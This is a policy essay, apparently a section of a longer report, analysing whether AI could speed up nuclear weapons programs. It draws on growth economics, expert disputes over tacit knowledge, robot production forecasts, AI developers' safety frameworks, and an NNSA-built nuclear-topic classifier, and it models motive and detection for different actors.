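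Computing shows how much weak links can limit output. In his 2026 article on AI and growth, Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that saw the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, describes one of Jones's illustrative calculations. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 percent.

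That figure is very sensitive to σ. If half of the economy's inputs became effectively unlimited, output under the weak-links formula would rise by 19 percent with σ at 0.2 and by 100 percent with σ at 0.5. The calculation therefore supports the claim that weak links matter but doesn't reliably estimate how much.

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to study past American growth. They estimate that private businesses would have lost about 87 percent of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if their machines had kept improving at the old ones. Machines contributed most by taking over new tasks, because weak links soon limited the gains from doing the old ones better. For a weapons program, this suggests that a still better theorist would matter much less than an AI system that could work in a factory. The estimate is rough, however,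 since Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

Weak links may protect people less from other dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they slow the benefits of AI but could speed up the risks, because someone who wants to do damage, for example by hacking the financial system, may need to break only one link. Someone building a nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs every link to hold. By that reasoning, AI should make hacking more dangerous well before it makes new nuclear programs much faster.

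### The dispute over experts and tacit knowledge

Two recent articles disagree about how many of the links AI could strengthen. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models may soon stand in for some of the skilled people a weapons program needs and make tacit knowledge less of a barrier. Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on proliferation, and argues that a technology spreads in four stages and can stall at any of them.

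| Stage | What happens | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls and other regulation |
| Adoption | They put it into widespread use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, weak industry |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to make use of it | Poor governance, lack of motivation, systems that are hard to reorganize |
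| Stabilization | Other governments respond and reduce the effect | Arms control, stronger norms, confidence-building |

Most of Montgomery's evidence comes from older technologies. He counts at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 and says their success was limited. He also borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a system in which each side's reactions cancel much of the change. For example, governments tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's program and again after exposing the Khan network.

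Allison and Herzog reply that his cases involve hardware, which is hard to copy and use, while AI spreads and improves quickly and could itself pass on tacit knowledge. They add that companies have commercial reasons to make general-purpose models good at all of science, so nobody has to pay for a special system for weapons work, and that so many people already use these models that most governments can find citizens who know how to use them. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations.

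They are clearly right about diffusion, since anyone with an internet connection can reach a capable model. Their case is weaker on adoption. Ukraine's drone racers already had the flying skills the army needed. People who use a chatbot at work have learned to ask it questions, but not to tell whether its answer about an unfamiliar industrial plant is right. In the biology trial, AI had no clear effect on whether novices completed the core laboratory tasks. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that models already pass on tacit knowledge, although newer models would probably do better.

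In his essay, Montgomery discusses AI mostly as a tool for analysts trying to find weapons programs, and says little about it as an adviser to the people running one. Unlike a machine part, an AI adviser can explain how to use it. It could also help a country train the engineers whose absence had limited its adoption of earlier technologies. Montgomery's argument about how governments react also depends on timing. Governments strengthened the rules after each discovery, sometimes years after the program had begun, and AI has been improving much faster than treaties change.

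The two articles agree that physical work limits how fast a program can go. Allison and Herzog write that "material throughput and physics impose hard stops", even on a program with superhuman design help. They therefore disagree with Montgomery mainly about how much of the rest of the schedule is learning. Suppose that in the invented program, two of the five years of materials production go to learning how to run the plants and three to building them. If AI makes only theory and engineering ten times faster, the program takes 7.3 years. If it also makes the learning in the plants ten times faster, the program takes 5.5 years. If Montgomery is right and the program can't use the help, it takes close to ten years. Nobody has measured the real division between learning and building, though Oak Ridge and Fogbank suggest that learning can take many months.

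Allison and Herzog also present a numerical model, but it can't settle the question. Their index is a score for tools that help a weapons program minus a score for tools that hinder it. They started the helpful tools at 20 and the hindering tools at 50 to reflect a general view that the hindering tools are ahead. In three scenarios, the helpful tools' score doubles every 36, 25 or 7 months at first, then levels off at 120, a ceiling that represents the limits on materials. They call the index a "heuristic framework" that is "not intended as a predictive tool".

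The 7-month figure comes from the pace of improvement in AI models generally. Using it here assumes that a model twice as capable gives a weapons program twice as much help, at least until the score nears its ceiling. That may be wrong, because in the invented program, making theory a hundred times faster instead of ten times hardly changed the finishing date. The index is more useful for showing what happens if the two sets of tools improve at very different rates.

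Allison and Herzog also argue that if AI makes a bomb look easier to build, governments that were deterred by the difficulty might decide to try, even if AI wouldn't speed up the work. Montgomery would answer that Sweden, Switzerland and Japan stopped at an early stage because they had no clear motive to continue. Less difficulty would change little for countries like these, but it could matter more for a government that wants a weapon and doubts its own scientists.

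### AI as a manager

The AI systems in this dispute mainly give advice. Future systems might also run projects, operate machines or do most of an economy's physical work, and could then speed up materials production and organization too.

An AI manager could keep schedules, compare progress reports with what suppliers had delivered, and warn of a shortage before it stopped the work. It might also reduce the burden of communication in a large staff by keeping everyone informed. Brooks's law, a rule of thumb from software engineering, holds that adding people to a late project can make it later because they all have to communicate. Doubling a staff from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 45 to 190. *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues, however, that when a task is new, people still have to make the difficult judgments one after another, and extra agents don't shorten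 that sequence.

Current AI systems are not close to being able to manage a weapons program. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects AI to transform industry, but he compares watching Anthropic's Claude run a small shop to watching a child with a lemonade stand, and his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

An AI manager would still answer to the same government, and a ruler who ignores his engineers could ignore it too, or replace it with one that agrees with him. AI might speed up the analysis before a decision, as the British report did for Vannevar Bush, but it can't make a cabinet want a bomb or a finance ministry pay for one. In the invented program, halving the two years spent on organization would save one year. If the ruler believed it, a forecast that kept the program from building a plant that would fail might save more.

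### Capable robots

Robots would help with materials production and could do some of the hands-on engineering. Their effect on a program's schedule would depend on how many exist and what they can do. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, about an eighth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Most can't yet do much useful work.

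If robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, manufacturers would still need time to build them. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Existing supplies of one type of gear limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. At 1.5 million a year, one month's output would match the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, so a shortage of robots probably wouldn't delay an individual weapons program.

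Such a program would no longer have to replace a fifth of its builders every month, as Hanford did. But it would still have to wait for specialized equipment and run its plants long enough to produce material. Money and urgency don't remove these delays quickly. Even with massive government funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War. However, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build more robots. Including those robots would shorten their estimates after the first few rounds of production.

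Estimated speed-ups for laboratories are much larger. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) models speed-ups of about 100 times for cognitive research tasks and 25 times for physical ones. In the invented program, these figures would cut theory and engineering to 11 days and materials production to about ten weeks. The program would still take 2.2 years, almost all of it spent on organization. But a speed-up of 25 times is implausible for a large plant, because laboratory robots gain much of their speed by running many small experiments at once, whereas a government building its first plant has to finish one large project.

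### Largely automated industry

Binder considers what would happen if AI could do all the work people do, including by controlling robots. Factories today need workers, which they can't make. If machines replaced the workers, industry could make everything it needs to expand. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would take 20 months.

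These figures measure how much an economy produces, but what matters for a weapons program is how soon it can finish one project. An economy can double its output by building twice as many plants at once, even if each plant takes as long to build as before. If machinery were abundant, a program could buy some equipment from stock instead of waiting for it to be made, and could run more machines side by side to produce material sooner. But the time needed to design, build and start up the first plant would not fall by half each time the economy doubled.

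Automated industry could have a larger effect on which countries are able to try to build nuclear weapons. Kroenig found that countries above a modest level of industrial capacity were far more likely to acquire them than similar countries below it. Binder expects that many countries with small populations could build an enormous industrial base once industry no longer needed workers. A government that had lost its best scientists to emigration, as Yugoslavia did, would also need them less.

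| Kind of work | Systems that could shorten it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical insight | Advisers available today | Experiments that need equipment or material |
| Engineering know-how | Better advisers, then capable robots | Building things, testing them and correcting mistakes |
| Materials production | Robots and automated industry | Construction, equipment deliveries, running the plants |
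| Organization | AI managers | Political decisions, agreement on money, reactions from other governments |

### How long the physical limits could last

Jones and Tonetti expect the limits imposed by weak links to ease slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In a much faster scenario, where the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe these numbers as preliminary.

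Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that automation will come sooner than he assumes. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy in under six years. The post predicts at least 30 percent, which would double it in under three. An earlier review of the arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but concluded that high confidence was unwarranted. It listed physical bottlenecks and the strength of regulation among the main unknowns.

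Binder answers the argument from weak links by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. But the freed workers couldn't do the remaining task if it needed a skill that few people have, because, as Kremer's model implies, many beginners can't replace an expert. Machining, construction and assembly employ large numbers of people, so Binder may well be right about most of industry. A first nuclear weapons program is more likely to be held up by a shortage of rarer skills, and it would need AI to master those too.

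AI systems that mainly give advice leave the physical limits in place. Those limits would weaken considerably if robots could do skilled factory work, and the invented program illustrates the order in which that might happen. Fast advice on theory, engineering and running the plants shortens the program to 5.5 years. Robots that halve the three years of construction shorten it to four, and an AI manager that halves the time spent on organization shortens it to three. Construction then takes up half the remaining time and organization a third.

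The change might not help a weapons program at first. Binder expects such AI to set off an investment boom in which companies compete for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods rise. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and total output would take several years. A government that started building its plants during the boom would compete with robot manufacturers for the same equipment, and might have to wait longer for it than it would today.

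## How AI developers and governments assess nuclear uplift

As long as AI systems mainly give advice, the companies that make them have some control over who gets it and on which subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. All three set thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra precautions) for biological weapons, but they disagree about whether nuclear weapons need one.

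### Where the frameworks put nuclear weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates tracked categories, which the company measures when it releases a model, from research categories, which it is still working out how to assess. Biological and chemical weapons are in a tracked category, while nuclear weapons are in a research category with radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

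OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails to meet. Nuclear risk meets the severity criterion, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It most likely fails on measurability, though its novelty is also doubtful because states built nuclear weapons long before AI could help them.

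OpenAI's framework requires the company to have strong AI safeguards in place before releasing a model that could help a novice create a known biological threat. If a model reaches a higher level of biological ability, the company must stop developing it until it has worked out what precautions would be enough. The framework has no such levels for nuclear weapons, only a plan to strengthen AI safeguards in consultation with the US government.

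OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk includes help that would "significantly accelerate" a program without anyone detecting it. This is close to the question of how much AI could speed up a program, and the biological thresholds include no similar criterion. But OpenAI doesn't say how much acceleration would count as significant.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The categories had not visibly changed by November 17, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), an account of how it tested the model. The card's chapter on tracked abilities covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

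Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a single domain. It sets a "critical" level of ability for the domain and a lower "tracked" level, which is new in this version. Google tests a new model against these levels before its first general release, and a model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that the precautions are good enough. The framework therefore formally covers nuclear weapons, but a single result for all four kinds of weapon can hide differences between them, since a model might be close to the critical level in biology and far from it in nuclear work.

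The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover only chemical and biological weapons. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. The other applies to models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Nuclear work could fall only under a separate threshold, for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. Anthropic lists weapons development as an example of such work, but for now it tests only how far AI could do this for AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

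In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to its policy for models that could substantially help the CBRN programs of "moderately resourced" states, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). That was the clearest public threshold any of the three companies had set for a national program. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the July version doesn't include the threshold. The company no longer promises to measure whether its models could give states this kind of help, but its usage rules still forbid helping anyone make nuclear weapons.

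| Company | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | research category, with a definition but no levels | tracked, with two levels |
| Google | part of a combined CBRN domain | part of the same domain |
| Anthropic | no threshold of their own; weapons development is an example under automated research | two thresholds, shared with chemical weapons |

### What the laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen under the law is by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a nuclear weapon. The law exempts information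 that is available elsewhere in much the same form. Much nuclear theory has been in libraries since the 1960s, so the exemption probably covers most of the physics information a model could provide.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, including CBRN attacks and accidents. For that risk, they consider whether a model would significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the harm they could do. Like the California law, the code lets each company set its own thresholds.

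These rules have made companies mention nuclear risk where their own policies might have left it out, but have so far done less to make companies measure it. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of requirements, and CBRN is one of its four categories. But the upper two of its three CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical abilities, so a model that greatly helped a nuclear program would not clearly fit above the bottom tier. Anthropic's separate compliance document for SB 53 also lists nuclear threats.

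### Why so little evidence is public

A test of nuclear uplift needs a realistic task and someone who can tell whether the answer is right. Researchers in biology could recruit students, give half of them access to AI and publish the results, but in nuclear work the answers are secret. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment someone creates it, even at a private company. An AI developer could therefore create classified information by writing its own answer key.

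OpenAI accepts that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI safety, describes a similar problem for nuclear security (the protection of civil nuclear sites and materials) in its *Research Update* (2026). Without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to work out how harm might happen, design good tests or choose a sensible threshold.

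Developers can still test models on published nuclear science. But the Nth Country physicists had already shown how far good graduates could get with published theory, so a high score would mostly confirm that a model knows the published material. It would provide little evidence about engineering and none about how many months a program might save.

Governments can do the testing that requires secret information. In October 2024 President Biden directed the Department of Energy to develop rapid tests of whether AI models could add to nuclear and radiological risks, including tests that use classified information. The work falls mainly to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which had started testing Anthropic's models earlier that year. In its 2025 system cards, Anthropic said that it did not test its models for nuclear risks itself and did not publish NNSA's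 results. NNSA gave the company only general metrics and guidance, to protect nuclear secrets.

Under this arrangement, the people who run the tests can judge the answers, but outsiders can't check whether NNSA made a fair comparison with work done without AI, or whether it measured speed at all. NNSA also wants AI to shorten its own weapons work. If it recorded how much time AI saves its designers and engineers, it would have better evidence than any developer could gather about how much AI helps experts. It has not published such a figure.

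### A classifier for nuclear conversations

Anthropic and NNSA also built a classifier, a second AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from ordinary ones about power stations, medicine, history or policy. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and reported that it was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. The company had begun using the classifier on conversations with Claude and offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

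An accuracy figure combines missed dangers with false alarms, and the balance between them matters. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught about 95 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the innocent ones. That is a good result, but the test used only a few hundred prompts, all artificial. If 150 of them were innocent, flagging none would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2 percent. At that rate, a million innocent conversations would produce 20,000 false alarms, almost certainly far more than the number of correct alarms. Someone would have to review them, and many would involve students or reactor engineers.

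The classifier also identifies only what a conversation is about, not whether the answers would have provided uplift. A worrying conversation might contain nothing that the user couldn't have found in a textbook. Knowing the topic may be enough for a company to decide what to block, but it isn't enough to estimate how much faster a program would go.

### Is the obstacle material or knowledge?

The Frontier Model Forum held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organization. In its initial findings, published in January 2026, the Forum concluded that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous nuclear knowledge. It therefore suggested that testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear sites might do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do.

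The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in concluding that others are mostly responsible for the solution. But nuclear security experts contributed to the finding, and it is consistent with the Manhattan Project, which spent most of its money on plants to produce fissile material.

The workshops covered only civil nuclear material and facilities. They excluded weapons development because studying it would require classified information. Someone trying to steal material has to get past guards and locks, while a government trying to produce it has to build factories and train people to run them, and part of that work is learning. The finding is therefore strong for groups that could never make their own material, but it doesn't establish how much AI could help a state that can.

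Allison and Herzog are more worried, because they expect AI to supply some of the skill that states have lacked. Their view is compatible with the Forum's because they mostly describe a different actor. The Forum does not dismiss the danger either. It thinks AI is more likely to worsen existing threats than to create new ones, and it calls its analysis preliminary.

### Four types of actor

For an individual or a group outside government, the biggest obstacle is getting fissile material. AI could improve such a group's chances at everything else and still leave it with almost no chance overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever getting the material and a 1 in 10 chance of managing the rest, which makes its overall chance 1 in 100,000. If AI raised the second chance to 5 in 10, the overall chance would still be only 1 in 20,000.

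That fivefold increase matters, but even perfect advice could not raise the group's chance above 1 in 10,000, while better protection of material could reduce it toward zero. Making the group one-fifth as likely to obtain material would cancel the AI's whole effect. Knowledge would matter much more if material ever went missing, because the group's ignorance would then be one of the few obstacles left. AI safeguards are therefore worth keeping, even though they are not the main defense.

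A state without a nuclear industry can in principle produce fissile material, but it lacks people who know how to build and run the plants, and often a government that can manage them. Libya had money, a supplier and decades to work, but made no real progress. AI would be most useful to such a state for training engineers. If it helped train a few hundred competent ones over several years, it could remove a shortage that stopped earlier programs. The state would still have to organize the work, so AI would most likely raise the program's chance of success somewhat, but the program would remain slow.

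A state with a civil nuclear industry already has engineers, and most such states have chosen not to build a weapon, so the first obstacle is the political decision. If a government decided to build one, building the plants and getting them to run reliably would probably take the longest. AI could save more calendar time in such a state than in a country like Libya, because the state's engineers could recognize good advice and act on it.

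States that already have nuclear weapons know how to make them, and the newest American plants are late for reasons that are mostly physical or organizational. For these states, AI uplift would mean maintaining or enlarging an arsenal sooner, which could worsen an arms race. Developers' AI safeguards have little bearing on this work. OpenAI agreed to install its models at Los Alamos, and other governments could build or adapt their own.

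| Actor | What holds it back most | What AI uplift would probably mean |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or group | Access to material | Better chances at steps that rarely matter without material |
| State without a nuclear industry | Engineering know-how and organization | More trained people, and a somewhat higher chance of success |
| State with a civil nuclear industry | The decision to build, then materials production | A shorter program, if the government starts one |
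| State with nuclear weapons | Plants, budgets and management | Faster upkeep or a larger arsenal |

### Why the lone novice is the wrong model

The companies designed most of their weapons thresholds around people with few resources. Anthropic's refer to someone with an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's to someone with a basic relevant technical background. This makes sense for biology, where the companies fear that a small team could cause mass deaths without a national industry behind it. But only programs backed by a government have ever built nuclear weapons.

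A test with novices could therefore understate or overstate a model's risk. If it asked whether a novice with AI could complete the whole project, almost any model would appear safe, even one that could take two years off a national program, because the novice has no fissile material. If the test instead asked novices questions about nuclear physics, a good model might greatly improve their scores and appear dangerous, even though it had only taught them information they could find in a library.

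Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is a better starting point for assessing nuclear uplift, because it assumes a team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates. Even those resources are small by nuclear standards, since Iraq spent about a billion dollars without producing a nuclear weapon.

States would also try harder than most testers do to get dangerous abilities out of a model. Google observes that outsiders may put far more effort into this than the company puts into its own testing. A government with its own computer scientists could spend years adapting a model to its needs, so a developer's test over a few weeks is best read as a minimum estimate of what such a government could achieve.

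### Adding motive and detection

A threat model for states has to start with whether a government would try at all, and then ask whether it would finish before others stopped it. As a simple calculation:

chance of a new weapon = chance that the state starts × chance that it finishes before others stop it

In the invented example from earlier, faster theory and engineering shortened a ten-year program to 7.3 years, and faster learning in the plants shortened it to 5.5. If the program would always succeed when left alone, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that other governments discover and stop it, its chance of surviving is 0.9 raised to the number of years it takes. The table shows the results for yearly chances of 10 and 20 percent.

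| Length of program | Chance of finishing at 10% a year | Chance of finishing at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, without AI | 35% | 11% |
| 7.3 years | 46% | 20% |
| 5.5 years | 56% | 29% |

AI makes success more likely in both columns, simply by giving other governments less time to stop the program. But better detection has a larger effect in this example. Even the fastest program is less likely to finish with a 20 percent yearly risk of being stopped than the slowest program is with a 10 percent risk.

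A real program's risk of detection varies from year to year. A few theorists with computers are much harder to detect than a large plant under construction, so time saved early may reduce the risk of detection less than time saved later. Discovery also doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop a program, as North Korea demonstrated.

Motive matters just as much. If the state has a 2 percent chance of starting the ten-year program and a 35 percent chance of then succeeding, its overall chance of getting a weapon is 0.7 percent. If AI shortens the program to 7.3 years, the overall chance rises to 0.93 percent. A reassuring alliance that cut the chance of starting to 1.5 percent would bring it back to 0.7 percent. If the government instead came to believe that AI had made the bomb easy to build, and its chance of starting rose to 3 percent, the overall chance would be 1.4 percent, double the original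 0.7 percent. A threat model limited to technical help would miss most of that increase.

Nobody knows the actual numbers, and they differ widely between countries. The calculation still shows what needs estimating better than a quiz for novices does, because political analysts and intelligence agencies already study motive and detection.

### AI safeguards, protected material and inspections

AI safeguards are probably most useful against individuals, small groups and poorly equipped states that depend on commercial services. Refusing help and watching for suspicious requests places little burden on a developer, and a pattern of requests might sometimes give the authorities early warning. Safeguards are less useful against a capable state, because one company's safeguards cover only that company's models.

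Google considers other companies' models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. It reasons that if rival models are just as capable and have few precautions, releasing another adds little risk. This will often be true for a state that can choose among many models. It also means that each company's caution does little until the others follow, and Google acknowledges that some precautions work well only if the whole industry adopts them.

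AI safeguards can also do harm, since a filter strict enough to remove everything relevant would hinder reactor operators, doctors and the inspectors who look for weapons programs. The Forum finds it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is dangerous without material or access to a site. Developers could instead remove sensitive information before training a model, but researchers have not yet established how well that works.

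Protecting existing nuclear material deserves priority as a defense against groups outside government, because it works against all of them, whatever AI they use. It does nothing about a state that makes its own material. The world relies on IAEA safeguards and national intelligence to deal with such states, and AI could reduce the time both have to work.

AI could reduce the time other governments have to spare by a larger proportion than it shortens a weapons program. Suppose a program needs three more years after the first clear sign of it appears, and other governments need two years to agree on a response and carry it out. They have a year to spare. If AI shortened the three years by a quarter, they would have only three months to spare. Inspectors would have to find the program about nine months earlier to restore the original margin.

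AI may help them do that, as Montgomery expects, by searching satellite images, trade records and inspection reports. But inspectors would still need access to the sites. While they are shut out of Iran's bombed sites, they can't use AI in Vienna to find out what has become of the enriched uranium.
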